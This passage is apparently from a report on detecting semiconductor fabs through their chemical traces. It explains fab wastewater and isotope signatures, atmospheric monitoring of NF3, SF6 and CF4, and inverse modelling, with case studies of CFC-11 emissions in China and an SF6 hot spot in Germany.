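Abatement moves most of the fluorine into the scrubber water as fluoride. The 100 tonnes of NF3 in the worked example contain about 80 tonnes of fluorine, and only around 1% of that leaves the stack as NF3 or CF4, unless the burners create more. Treatment plants usually add calcium to the water, which turns the fluoride into solid calcium fluoride. If they captured all the fluoride, the 100 tonnes of NF3 would produce about 160 tonnes of this solid.

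The amount of fluoride therefore follows gas use more closely than stack emissions do. Better abatement can cut the NF3 leaving the stack by 90% while hardly changing the amount of fluoride. But some of the fluoride comes from the hydrofluoric acid that fabs use to wash and etch wafers, not from process gases.

Other substances in the wastewater differ mainly in how long they last:

| Substance | Why a fab uses it | What happens to it |
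|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | Cleaning wafers and depositing nitride films | Bacteria turn it into nitrate, often within days or weeks |
| Solvents, such as isopropyl alcohol | Drying wafers and thinning resist | Much of it evaporates, and it breaks down in air within days |
| Tetramethylammonium hydroxide (TMAH) | Developing the resist | Highly toxic, but adapted bacteria can break it down |
| PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals | Ingredients of resists and coatings | Many pass through ordinary treatment and persist in water |
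| Copper and other metals | Wiring the chip and polishing its layers | They do not break down, and collect in sludge and sediment |

The US greenhouse gas rule does not cover any of these discharges. Local permits often limit the concentration of a substance in the water, so calculating the total released also requires the flow rate. A fab that discharged 20,000 cubic metres a day with 10 milligrams of fluoride per litre would release 200 kg of fluoride a day, or 73 tonnes a year. At the same flow, one microgram of a PFAS compound per litre would amount to about 7 kg a year.

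Those 7 kg could still be useful to an investigator, because many PFAS compounds last long enough to build up in groundwater or sediment. This residue can show that a fab once operated, but it is less useful for showing whether the fab still does. Ammonia and solvents disappear much sooner, so finding them suggests a recent release, though many other industries also use them.

Several steps in chipmaking can release metals. Fabs deposit copper, the main wiring metal, from a solution and then polish away the excess. They also use tungsten, cobalt, tantalum and titanium in contacts and barrier layers, and hafnium in the thin insulating layer that helps control each transistor. Some fabs treat copper-bearing water separately to recover the metal, so the amount of copper in the final discharge may be a poor indicator of how much the fab used.

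### Dopants and isotopes

A dopant is an element that a fab adds to silicon in small amounts to change how the silicon conducts electricity. The most common dopants are boron, phosphorus and arsenic. An ion implanter turns a source gas into ions, uses a magnet to select those of the right mass, and fires them into the wafer. Engineers also implant germanium to break up the crystal structure at the surface, which stops the dopant from travelling too deep.

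The magnet selects one isotope at a time and wastes the others. Natural boron is about 80% boron-11 and 20% boron-10, so many fabs buy boron trifluoride enriched to more than 99% boron-11, which gives a stronger beam from the same gas. Fabs can also buy germanium tetrafluoride enriched in germanium-72, which makes up about 27% of natural germanium. Germanium-74 is more common, but its mass is so close to that of arsenic-75 that arsenic left over from an earlier job could contaminate the beam.

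As with uranium, an altered isotope ratio survives chemical reactions and shows that somebody has processed the element. But the quantities are tiny. At a fairly heavy dose of 10¹⁵ ions per square centimetre, a 300 mm wafer (707 square centimetres) receives about 7 × 10¹⁷ boron atoms, which weigh 13 micrograms. A fab that processed 50,000 wafers a month would implant about 8 g of boron a year in one such step.

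It would use much more than that, because most of the source gas never reaches the wafer. If only 2% did, the step would take about 400 g of boron a year. Implanters usually send their exhaust through solid absorbers, which trap most of the toxic gases. The used absorbers and the inside of the pumps would therefore hold far more of the enriched boron than the air outside. Any that reached the wastewater would mix with natural boron from detergents, glassmaking and the water supply.

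### Tin and hydrogen from EUV machines

An EUV lithography machine makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, about 50,000 times a second. A droplet 25 micrometres wide weighs about 0.06 micrograms. At that rate, a machine uses roughly 250 g of tin a day, or 90 kg a year if it runs continuously.

Nearly all of this tin should stay inside the light source, where collectors catch it and technicians remove it during maintenance. A little settles on the mirror that gathers the light. Hydrogen flows constantly past the mirror to remove this tin, reacting with it to form stannane (SnH4), an unstable gas that easily breaks down and leaves tin on other surfaces. Traces are therefore most likely in the light source, its exhaust pipes and the pumps, and on the tools and clothing of the people who service them.

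The hydrogen leaves through the exhaust, where fabs usually burn it, producing water vapour. Any that escapes mixes with air that already contains about 500 parts per billion of hydrogen. Tin lasts longer, but fabs and electronics factories also use it in solder.

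## What do atmospheric monitoring stations show about fab gases?

Monitoring stations around the world measure the fluorinated gases that fabs release. Scientists can use these measurements to estimate global emissions of a gas fairly accurately, but estimates for a country or large region are less accurate. The error in a national estimate is usually much larger than the emissions of any one fab.

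### The two networks

The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE) and its two predecessors have measured trace gases since 1978. In *Global emissions and abundances of chemically and radiatively important trace gases*, Western, Rigby and colleagues (2025) use measurements from seven AGAGE stations to estimate worldwide emissions of 42 gases. They chose stations that little nearby pollution reaches, including those on the west coast of Ireland, in Barbados, high in the Swiss Alps and in Tasmania.

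The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) runs the other network. Its partners fill flasks with air at remote sites and send them to a laboratory in Boulder, Colorado. NOAA's *Atmospheric trace gas measurements* lists 26 sites for one set of NF3 flask samples. A flask captures air at one moment, so it can easily miss a passing plume, whereas AGAGE instruments measure the air on site many times a day.

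For chip gases, the most useful AGAGE station is probably Gosan, on a 72-metre cliff at the south-western tip of South Korea's Jeju Island. It is about 100 km from the Korean mainland, 250 km from Japan's Kyushu and 500 km from Shanghai, and the wind brings air from each at different times of year. The station samples the air every 130 minutes and has measured NF3 since November 2013. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* uses Gosan's data to estimate emissions from eastern China, the two Koreas and western Japan. Monitoring coverage is poor for Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips. Arnold and colleagues could say only that Taiwan's CF4 emissions were probably below 500 tonnes a year.

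### Measuring a few molecules in a trillion

Scientists give these concentrations in parts per trillion (ppt), the number of molecules of a gas per trillion molecules of dry air. At 4.2 ppt, a litre of air contains about 100 billion NF3 molecules, which together weigh 12 picograms, roughly as much as three of the one-micrometre uranium oxide particles described earlier.

AGAGE's instrument, the Medusa, therefore has to concentrate the gas before measuring it:

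1. Air flows through a very cold trap, which holds back the trace gases while most of the nitrogen and oxygen pass through.
2. The instrument warms the trap and moves the gases to a second one, at temperatures that leave behind most of the krypton. Krypton is far more abundant than NF3 and would swamp the detector.
3. The gases travel down a long, thin tube, the chromatography column, at different speeds and come out at different times.
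4. A mass spectrometer breaks up the molecules and counts fragments of a chosen mass. For NF3 this is 52 atomic mass units, the mass of a molecule that has lost one fluorine atom.
5. The instrument measures a standard gas of known concentration before and after the air, to correct for drift.

NF3 is especially hard to measure because it boils at −129°C and is difficult to trap and separate. In 2018 the Medusa was the only instrument shown to measure it in outdoor air, and about 20 were operating worldwide.

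Germany had no NF3 measurements until February 2023, when Goethe University Frankfurt installed a Medusa instrument at its Taunus Observatory. Engel and Meixner (2026) report the results in *Climate Neutrality by 2050*. The table combines their NF3 figure with the worldwide SF6 average from NOAA's *Trends in Atmospheric Sulfur Hexafluoride (SF6)*. Repeatability is the typical scatter in an instrument's repeated measurements of the same gas.

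| Gas | Background concentration | Repeatability | Repeatability in ppt |
|---|---|---|---|
| NF3 | 4.2 ppt (mid-2025) | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| SF6 | 12.4 ppt (November 2025) | 0.3% | 0.04 |
| CF4 | 86 ppt (2020) | 0.1% | 0.09 |

World emissions of about 15,000 tonnes of CF4 a year raise its concentration by roughly 1 ppt annually, so it is probably just over 90 ppt now. To find a source, an analyst has to detect a small rise above the background. The Medusa measures CF4 most precisely in percentage terms, but the CF4 background is so high that the smallest detectable rise is no smaller than for NF3.

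### How the first measurements contradicted the industry

Until 2008, nobody had measured NF3 in the atmosphere. Chipmakers had adopted it as a cleaner replacement for perfluorocarbons, and the industry estimated that only about 2% of it escaped. Weiss, Mühle and colleagues tested this estimate in *Nitrogen trifluoride in the global atmosphere* (2008), using eleven stored samples of clean air from California and Tasmania. The oldest Californian sample, from 1978, contained 0.015 ppt, and the newest, from March 2008, contained 0.478 ppt.

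They calculated a worldwide average of 0.454 ppt for mid-2008, rising by 0.053 ppt a year. NF3 lasts for centuries, so nearly all of that rise had to come from new emissions. To get their mass, multiply the rise by the amount of air in the lower atmosphere (1.67 × 10²⁰ moles) and by the mass of a mole of NF3 (71 grams):

0.053 × 10⁻¹² × 1.67 × 10²⁰ × 71 ≈ 6.3 × 10⁸ grams, or 630 tonnes a year

The researchers' own model, which allowed for the slow mixing of air between the hemispheres, gave 620 tonnes. For 2006 it gave 563 tonnes, about four times an earlier estimate of 140 tonnes from industry data.

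The share of NF3 production that escaped depended on how much the industry made, which was uncertain. Weiss and colleagues used an estimate of 4,000 tonnes a year, which meant that 16% escaped. Scientific American's *Electronics Industry Changes the Climate with New Greenhouse Gas* reported that the manufacturer Air Products put world production at 7,300 tonnes. That would lower the share to about 8.5%, still four times what the industry had assumed.

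The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for recent years. At the Taunus Observatory, background NF3 rose from 3.3 ppt in February 2023 to 4.0 ppt in February 2025. That is 0.35 ppt a year, or about 4,100 tonnes a year, nearly seven times the 2008 rate. Because the two concentrations are rounded and come from one station, the result could easily be off by several hundred tonnes.

Such a worldwide total is hard to dispute because it requires no wind model and no cooperation from the companies or countries that release the gas, but it does not show where the gas came from.

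### Inverse modelling, step by step

Scientists use inverse modelling to work out where the gases come from. They work back from measured concentrations and winds to the likely location and size of the emissions. For example, the 2018 study by Arnold and colleagues used measurements from a single polluted region, taken at Gosan.

Modellers first have to separate pollution from the background. The background changes slowly as gas from the whole hemisphere mixes, while pollution appears as short peaks when the air has recently passed over a source. AGAGE's standard method fits a smooth curve through the lowest daily values over about four months and treats anything well above it as pollution. Arnold and colleagues instead started from clean-air measurements at Mace Head in Ireland, then had the model adjust this background according to which of 11 directions the air came from, because Gosan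 receives much more air from the south in summer.

A computer model then reconstructed where the air had been. For each hour, it released 5,000 imaginary particles at Gosan and traced their paths back through the previous 30 days of weather. Air can pick up emissions while it is near the ground, so the model recorded how long the particles spent in the lowest 40 metres over each map square. From this it calculated how much a steady release from that square would raise the concentration at Gosan.

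They also needed a starting guess, called the prior. For this, they took national emissions from EDGAR, a European database that estimates emissions from industrial activity, and spread each country's total evenly over its land. They had little confidence in these figures, so they assumed each could be wrong by 100 times its value.

The fit then brings all this together. The basic relation is:

*y* = *Hx* + residual

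Here *y* is the list of measurements, *x* the list of unknown emissions and background adjustments, and *H* the table of effects from the wind model. The computer looks for the *x*, with no negative emissions, that makes the following score as small as possible:

*C* = (*Hx* − *y*)ᵀ *R*⁻¹ (*Hx* − *y*) + (*x* − *x*p)ᵀ *B*⁻¹ (*x* − *x*p)

The first part of the score grows as the modelled concentrations depart from the measured ones, and the second as the emissions depart from the prior, *x*p. *R* contains the uncertainties of the measurements and the wind model, and *B* those of the prior. A larger uncertainty gives the corresponding mismatch less weight. Arnold and colleagues gave the prior such a large uncertainty that their emissions estimates depended almost entirely on the measurements.

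Measurement errors make a distant region's emissions harder to estimate than a nearby region's. In an invented example, 100 tonnes of NF3 a year from a nearby region raise the concentration at the station by 0.10 ppt when the wind blows from there, while the same amount from a distant region raises it by only 0.02 ppt. On Monday the air has crossed only the nearby region, and NF3 is 0.30 ppt above the background, so that region must be releasing 300 tonnes a year. On Tuesday the air has crossed both regions, and the excess is 0.40 ppt. The extra 0.10 ppt means that the distant region releases 500 tonnes a year. If each measurement has an error of 0.06 ppt, the estimate for the nearby region is uncertain by 60 tonnes a year and the estimate for the distant region by about 420.

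Thousands of measurements reduce this random error, but they don't remove errors that the wind model makes repeatedly. A common one is an error in the height of the layer in which pollution mixes. When the layer is shallow, a small error in its height greatly changes the predicted dilution of the gas, so Arnold and colleagues gave those hours less weight. Engel and Meixner, studying SF6, left out hours when the layer was less than 200 metres deep or the wind was slower than 1.5 m/s. Their model also repeated the fit 24 times, leaving out a tenth of the data each time.

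### What one station could show about East Asia

Arnold and colleagues first tried their method on CHF3, whose emissions other scientists had already estimated. Their figures for China differed from the earlier ones by 10% for 2008 and 22% for 2012, which suggested that the method worked reasonably well.

The best NF3 estimate was for South Korea, the closest large source to Gosan. It was 600 ± 70 tonnes in 2015, more than a quarter of a rough projection of world emissions for that year. NF3 from China was too diluted when it reached Gosan to give a useful estimate. Estimated CF4 emissions were 4,300 ± 2,700 tonnes from China in 2015 and 360 ± 110 tonnes from South Korea.

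The maps showed more detail where emissions were high, but even their smallest divisions covered about 3,300 square kilometres in South Korea, enough room for many factories. The model also assumed that emissions stayed constant for a whole year. CF4 emissions appeared fairly consistently in the north-west of the country, and the researchers attributed them to chipmaking. NF3 emissions also appeared on the south-east coast, near a plant in Ulsan that makes NF3. If the plant was responsible, some of the NF3 that analysts attribute to chip and display factories may instead come from the plants that make it.

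The estimate of 8,250 tonnes for China's CF4 emissions in 2012 was almost certainly wrong. Estimates for most other years were between 4,000 and 4,700 tonnes. The 2012 figure would have been 74% of the world total, and worldwide measurements showed no matching jump. The most likely cause is that the fit placed some emissions too far from Gosan, since a distant source has to be larger to produce the same peak. Arnold and colleagues noted that two stations on either side of a region would locate its emissions much better than one.

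### More stations, and the size of one fab

Later studies used more stations. Liu and Prinn (2024), in *Increases in global and East Asian nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) emissions*, combined data from eight AGAGE stations with a global atmospheric model. They found that global NF3 emissions grew from 1.93 ± 0.58 gigagrams (Gg, or thousand tonnes) in 2015 to 3.38 ± 0.61 Gg in 2021. East Asia accounted for about 73% of the increase, with 41% from China, 19% from South Korea and 13% from Japan.

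*Nitrogen Trifluoride Emissions in China from 2017 to 2021* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2024) used nine background stations inside China. The table compares the three studies' national figures.

| Study | Stations | Year | China, Gg of NF3 | South Korea, Gg of NF3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | Gosan | 2015 | Too uncertain | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Liu and Prinn | Eight AGAGE stations | 2015 | 0.93 ± 0.15 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
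| Liu and Prinn | Eight AGAGE stations | 2021 | 1.53 ± 0.20 | 0.65 ± 0.10 |
| Weng and colleagues | Nine Chinese stations | 2021 | 1.41 (1.28–1.55) | Not covered |

The two figures for China in 2021 agree well, even though they come from different stations and models. The two figures for South Korea in 2015 differ by 220 tonnes, about twice what their stated errors would suggest. Stated errors cover only the mistakes the modellers allowed for, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

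Even the stated uncertainty for China, 200 tonnes a year, is far larger than the emissions of a single fab. GlobalFoundries calculates that its Fab 7 in Singapore released about 6 tonnes of NF3 in 2024, so it would take more than 30 such fabs to emit 200 tonnes. A fab that released ten times as much would still account for less than a third of the uncertainty. The 200 tonnes is also only one standard deviation, so there is roughly a one in three chance that the true figure differs from the estimate by more than that.

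Changes in national emissions wouldn't reveal the opening or closing of a single fab either. Liu and Prinn's figures imply that China's emissions grew by an average of 100 tonnes a year, equivalent to adding the emissions of about 16 Fab 7s each year, and the growth was uneven. Weng and colleagues report a rise of 0.65 Gg between 2017 and 2020 but only 0.46 Gg between 2017 and 2021, so emissions must have fallen by about 190 tonnes in the final year.

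Liu and Prinn's figures for China are also harder to apply to AI chips because they include Taiwan, combining emissions from TSMC's main fabs with those from every NF3 source on the mainland.

Newer papers that cite Western and colleagues continue the NF3 record. A 2026 study by Yu and colleagues covers eight background stations from 2018 to 2024 and estimates regional emissions in China. Another, by Du and colleagues, estimates emissions of fully fluorinated gases from central-eastern China.

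### SF6 and perfluorocarbons

The atmospheric concentration of SF6 rose by 0.41 ppt in 2024, about twice its annual rise in 2000. Most of that rise has little to do with chips. China released 5.1 Gg (5,100 tonnes) in 2021, more than half of the world total and mainly from electrical equipment, according to Engel and Meixner's account of *Sustained growth of sulfur hexafluoride emissions in China inferred from atmospheric observations* (An, Prinn and colleagues, 2024). A large fab's SF6 would be very hard to distinguish from emissions on that scale. Fab 7, for example, released about 0.9 tonnes in 2024.

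Using data from a denser network of 22 European sites, Engel and Meixner found unusually high SF6 emissions in an area of south-west Germany about 130 km across. They estimated 59 ± 16 tonnes for 2020 and between 29 and 35 tonnes for each of the next three years. A separate team using a different wind model found the same hot spot but estimated only about half the emissions. The stations could therefore locate a source of a few tens of tonnes a year to within a region, but the amount emitted remained uncertain by a factor of two.

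This is much closer to what a fab emits. Fab 7 releases 15 to 26 tonnes of perfluorocarbons a year, and a network as dense as Europe's might detect that much if no larger source were nearby. But even after the fit, the German model failed to reproduce more than half of the pollution peaks at the Taunus Observatory.

In more than two years, the same observatory recorded only three NF3 peaks, all of about 0.5 ppt or less, while SF6 peaks occasionally exceeded 10 ppt. Engel and Meixner concluded that NF3 sources in the region were small, and they did not estimate emissions. Most of Germany's large chip fabs are around Dresden, nearly 400 km to the east. Distance, good abatement or both could explain why the observatory, near Frankfurt, detected so little NF3 from them.

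China also emits a large share of the world's perfluorocarbons. *Substantial increase in perfluorocarbons CF4 (PFC-14) and C2F6 (PFC-116) emissions in China* used a Chinese network to estimate that the country produced 42% to 66% of global CF4 emissions and 38% to 64% of global C2F6 emissions, depending on the year. Much of these emissions came from thinly populated western regions, where aluminium smelters are the likely source.

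### Chips, displays or solar panels?

A molecule of NF3 from a chip fab is identical to one from a factory that makes flat screens or solar panels, so researchers need other information to divide a region's total emissions among industries.

One way to identify the source of emissions is to compare the emission map with the locations of known factories. In China, this separates aluminium from electronics fairly well, because smelters and electronics factories are largely in different parts of the country. It works less well for distinguishing industries within electronics. Weng and colleagues found high NF3 emissions in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas and in Hubei province, and suggested that semiconductor industries there could have contributed. But Hubei's capital, Wuhan, has several large display factories as well as a major memory-chip maker. They also found high emissions in Hebei,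 Henan and Shandong, which they did not link to chipmaking.

Another approach is to estimate each industry's emissions from its output and typical gas use, then compare the sum with the atmospheric total. If the two match, the division between industries is plausible, though different divisions could give the same sum. The result also depends on the uncertain assumptions about abatement described earlier. Liu and Prinn made this kind of comparison for Japan, the only one of the three East Asian countries that reported its NF3 emissions to the UN each year. Their industry-based and atmospheric estimates were both higher than the official figure.

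Researchers have also used one gas as a tracer for another. If two gases come from the same places and analysts know the emissions of one, the ratio of their peaks gives the emissions of the other. Two studies used HCFC-22, a refrigerant, to estimate China's CF4 emissions for 2008 at between 1.4 and 3.1 Gg. Arnold and colleagues argued that these estimates were too low because the method assumes shared sources. HCFC-22 leaks from air conditioners and refrigerators wherever people live, whereas CF4 comes mainly from smelters and chip factories.

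Displays and solar panels may account for a large part of the NF3. In 2008, a manager at the gas supplier Linde told Scientific American that display makers clean chambers the size of a van, while chipmakers' chambers are closer to the size of a refrigerator. He also said that cleaning the equipment took a tonne of NF3 for each megawatt of solar panels. He seems to have meant thin-film panels, so the figure would be a poor guide to today's solar industry. Liu and Prinn expected displays in particular to increase emissions further.

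### Gaps, data access and funding

Monitoring is sparse outside Europe, North America and parts of East Asia. *China’s chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*, an Environmental Health News summary written partly with AI tools, lists central China, India and Russia as poorly monitored. The Chinese stations that Weng and colleagues used should improve coverage in China, at least for researchers who can get the data.

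To test how much a few stations matter, Engel and Meixner left out every German site and repeated the calculation. The estimate for the SF6 hot spot in 2023 fell from 29 ± 11 tonnes to 2 ± 17, while the national estimate changed much less, from 89 ± 15 tonnes to 102 ± 21. A country that refused to host stations, or switched them off, could therefore hide a regional source much more easily than its national total.

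AGAGE publishes its measurements. Western (2025), in *New data sets from the global AGAGE network of abundances and emissions*, describes monthly averages for more than 50 gases at individual stations. Chinese data are harder to obtain. In the September 2026 version of *All NF3 data contributed to WDCGG by GAW stations and mobiles*, the World Data Centre for Greenhouse Gases (WDCGG), which Japan's weather agency runs, lists contributors from American, European and Australian institutions but none from a Chinese one. Foreign scientists, including some from MIT and the University of Bristol, have worked on the Chinese data as co-authors. But an outside government that wanted to check China's emissions independently would have to rely on published estimates, Gosan, or an agreement to share the measurements.

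The networks also depend heavily on the United States. NASA is AGAGE's main funder, through grants to MIT and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, according to the WDCGG. Britain and NOAA also contribute, and several countries pay for stations on their own territory. South Korea's research foundation funded the Gosan measurements that Arnold and colleagues used. Budget cuts at NASA threatened data collection, according to the Environmental Health News summary.

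Both networks still publish data. The data centre received an update to Gosan's C2F6 record in December 2025, and NOAA's *GGGRN Data* shows new SF6 flask results from July 2026. Another of NOAA's SF6 flask datasets, from automatic samplers at ground sites, has not been updated since August 2023.

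## Have atmospheric measurements ever exposed a hidden or under-reported factory?

Atmospheric measurements have exposed illegal or under-reported industrial emissions more than once, but they could only narrow the source to a region. The closest treaty precedent is CFC-11, a gas that countries had agreed to stop making by 2010. In 2018, measurements showed that somebody was probably still producing it, and investigators on site then found makers and users in China. In Germany, monitoring stations traced unexpectedly high SF6 emissions to an area with one obvious likely source, a chemical plant that had reported emitting only 56 kg a year.

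### A banned gas that declined too slowly

Manufacturers used CFC-11 to form the bubbles in insulating foam. The gas destroys ozone, so a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required countries to phase out production. Emissions continued after 2010 because old foam leaks CFC-11 for decades, but they should have fallen as that stock ran down.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that CFC-11 emissions had risen. The concentration of CFC-11 at NOAA's remote sites fell by 2.1 ppt a year between 2002 and 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

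The change in CFC-11's concentration gives a rough estimate of emissions. CFC-11 lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere, so at a concentration of about 230 ppt, about 4.0 ppt should break down each year. If the concentration fell by only 1.0 ppt, new emissions must have replaced the other 3.0. One ppt of CFC-11 weighs about 23,000 tonnes, so emissions would be roughly 69,000 tonnes a year. The researchers' model gave 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2016, 13,000 ± 5,000 more than the average for 2002–2012.

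CFC-11 breaks down in the stratosphere, so a change in air circulation there could have slowed the decline in its atmospheric concentration without any new emissions. But the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, and simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce this. The simulations did suggest that changes in circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions.

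Old foam was an unlikely cause, because the share of its CFC-11 leaking each year would have had to double in 15 years. If demolishing old buildings were the cause, emissions should have risen first in the rich countries that used most of the gas in the 1970s, but US emissions had fallen. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was producing CFC-11 without reporting it.

Air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii gave a clue to where the CFC-11 was coming from. Each autumn, winds bring polluted air there from Asia. In the autumn samples, two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. This pointed to a source in eastern Asia but did not identify the country or the factory.

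### Reporters, investigators and a second set of stations

Investigators on the ground identified likely sources before the modellers did. In June 2018, a month after the study came out, The New York Times' *In a High-Stakes Environmental Whodunit, Many Clues Point to China* cited interviews, documents and advertisements that led to Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong province. UN Environment (2018) said that investigations by the newspaper and the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, pointed to eight factories in China.

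EIA published its own findings in July. It had contacted 25 producers of foam or foam ingredients and found 18 using CFC-11, according to the trade publication *Global Insulation*. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports that they were spread across ten provinces and that executives told the investigators the practice was common. Laboratories later found CFC-11 in foam samples that some of these companies had supplied. EIA also calculated that CFC-11 use on this scale could explain most of the extra emissions, but this is weaker evidence than the laboratory tests because it extends what a few companies said to a whole industry.

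In 2019, a team led by Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol traced part of the rise to eastern China by applying inverse modelling to air measurements from Gosan and from Hateruma, a Japanese island. The team found that the region had been emitting about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year since around 2013, mainly from in or around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Together the two provinces are almost as large as Germany, and Xingfu is about 800 km from Gosan. Rigby told Eos, a science magazine, "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes."

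The increase in eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has established where the rest came from.

### What Chinese inspectors found

China's environment ministry used intelligence to find three hidden production sites, which it described in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Carbon tetrachloride is the main raw material for CFC-11.

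| Site | Action taken | Where it was hidden | Carbon tetrachloride found | CFC-11 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dandong, Liaoning | July 2018 | Behind a seafood-processing workshop | 145 t | None reported |
| Mengzhou, Henan | July 2018 | In a machinery company's idle plant | 32.6 t | 29.9 t |
| Bo'ai, Henan | May 2019 | In a resin maker's idle workshop | 70 t | 13 t |

None of the three was in Shandong or Hebei. This may be because CFC-11 also escapes where companies make foam with it, so a map of emissions need not match a map of production.

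All the carbon tetrachloride could have made at most about 220 tonnes of CFC-11. Together with the 43 tonnes already made, that is less than 4% of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. The sites may have restocked many times, but inspectors found no production records at Dandong to show how much CFC-11 that site had made.

Inspections of companies that might be using the gas also found little. Between August and October 2018, the ministry inspected 1,172 companies, tested products from 394 of them and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan. When it checked 19 foam companies after EIA's report, it found CFC-11 at one and none at 12, and was still investigating the other six, according to EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. The practice may have been less common than EIA believed, or companies may have stopped once the story was in the news, and by then inspectors would have had difficulty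 telling which.

In a statement quoted by Hou (2019) in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, Chinese officials responded to the atmospheric evidence by welcoming long-term monitoring by foreign scientists, but said there was "great uncertainty" in the amounts and locations of the emissions. An industry association argued that foam makers could not have used much CFC-11, because sales of legal foaming agents matched China's foam output.

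The government also tightened control of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material. Companies that produce it as a by-product had to install meters to record their output, and from June 2019 the government stationed supervisors at all 16. Ten refrigerant makers set up a hotline with rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reporting illegal activity. China also planned its own monitoring network, with construction to start in 2021.

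### Emissions fall again

*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reported that global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes a year. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 concentrations stopped varying together with those of the other industrial gases in autumn 2019. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the global decline from the 2014–2017 average.

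Montzka and colleagues thought stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere was the probable cause. But emissions of carbon tetrachloride and a related gas from eastern China fell one to two years before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the first study appeared in May 2018.

The measurements are also a poor guide to CFC-11 production, because most of the gas stays in the foam at first. Montzka and colleagues estimated unreported production at anywhere from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018. The station data did show that a violation had taken place and, later, that it had largely ended.

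After the CFC-11 case, the treaty's members began expanding atmospheric measurements in important regions, according to Ray Weiss of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, quoted by the University of Bristol. China has further tightened its rules with a circular that took effect on 1 March 2026. It covers ozone-depleting substances and HFCs from production to disposal, including when they form as by-products, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs*.

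### SF6 in south-western Germany

The German hot spot was a much smaller source, measured by a much denser network. The Taunus Observatory recorded the highest SF6 concentrations of any European station in its network, with peaks when the wind blew from the south. Andreas Engel, who leads the team there, called this puzzling in Goethe University's *24,000 times more harmful to the climate than CO2*.

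Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues found in *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions* that an average of 37% of Germany's SF6 emissions between 2020 and 2023 came from a hot spot in the south-west. Official figures attributed most of the country's emissions to old soundproof windows, which release the gas when people dispose of them. Emissions from windows should be spread across the country, with somewhat more near large cities.

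Germany reported emissions of 132 tonnes for 2020, which agreed with the atmospheric estimate of 112 ± 26 tonnes within its uncertainty. The inventory probably overestimated emissions from windows and underestimated those from industry, so the errors offset each other in the national total. The researchers found these errors only when they mapped the emissions.

Their map was too coarse to identify a factory, since the model's grid squares were about 25 km across. They looked up what was in the area and found the only factory in Europe that produces and recycles SF6, the chemical company Solvay's plant at Bad Wimpfen. It is roughly 120 km from the Taunus Observatory and 55 km from another station at Karlsruhe. The plant's officially reported emissions were 56 kg a year, according to an open letter from the campaign group Umweltinstitut München (2025). If the plant released most of the roughly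 30 tonnes a year that the model placed in the hot spot, its actual emissions were hundreds of times higher than reported.

Governments disagreed about how much the study proved. According to the letter, the environment ministry of Hesse, the state where the Taunus Observatory stands, considered the plant's responsibility established. The ministry in Baden-Württemberg, which regulates the plant, said the analysis could not conclusively tie the emissions to one facility, as reported in Particle.news' *German Regulators Target Suspected SF6 Hotspot Near Heilbronn*. Baden-Württemberg was right that the atmospheric data alone could not do this, but officials then checked the site and found previously unknown SF6 releases. Solvay said it was taking measures but did not confirm a leak.

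Particle.news, which publishes machine-written summaries, reports that emissions have since fallen by about four-fifths, but this figure needs better confirmation. In September, Spiegelsberger (2026) wrote in *Nach Protest gegen Solvay*, for the same campaign group, that the state had acted but the leaks were not completely closed.

### HFC-23 and tracer tests

Fabs use HFC-23 (CHF3) for etching, but most of it comes from chemical plants, where it forms as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Gosan measurements show that emissions from eastern China do not match commitments under the Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. As with SF6 in Germany, investigators can start from a short list of known plants. Finding a fab from its HFC-23 emissions would be much harder, because emissions from the chemical plants would usually mask them.

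When investigators already suspect a plant, they can reduce the uncertainty about wind with a controlled tracer release. They release a harmless gas beside the plant at a known rate and measure both gases downwind. If the two mix in the same way, then:

*Q* = *Q*tracer × (*m* / *m*tracer)

*Q* is the plant's emission rate, *Q*tracer is the rate at which the team releases the tracer, and *m* and *m*tracer are the masses of the two gases above background in the same volume of air. Suppose the team releases 2 kg of tracer an hour and finds twice as much SF6 as tracer downwind. The plant must be emitting 4 kg an hour, or 35 tonnes a year if it does so continuously.

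A test like this could help settle how much the German plant emits, since the estimates for the hot spot differ by a factor of two. The team has to release the tracer close to the real leak and at a similar height, so it needs access to the site or its surroundings. A second source nearby could still distort the result.

### Would a single fab stand out as clearly?

A station's reading in ppt depends on the number of molecules that reach it, and a tonne of a light gas contains more molecules than a tonne of a heavy one. The table therefore compares the sources by molecules as well as by mass, again with GlobalFoundries' Fab 7 as the example fab.

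| Source | Tonnes a year | Molecules relative to the German hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra CFC-11 from eastern China | 7,000 | 250 |
| SF6 from the German hot spot | 30 | 1 |
| Perfluorocarbons from Fab 7 | 15 to 26 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| NF3 from Fab 7 | 6 | 0.4 |
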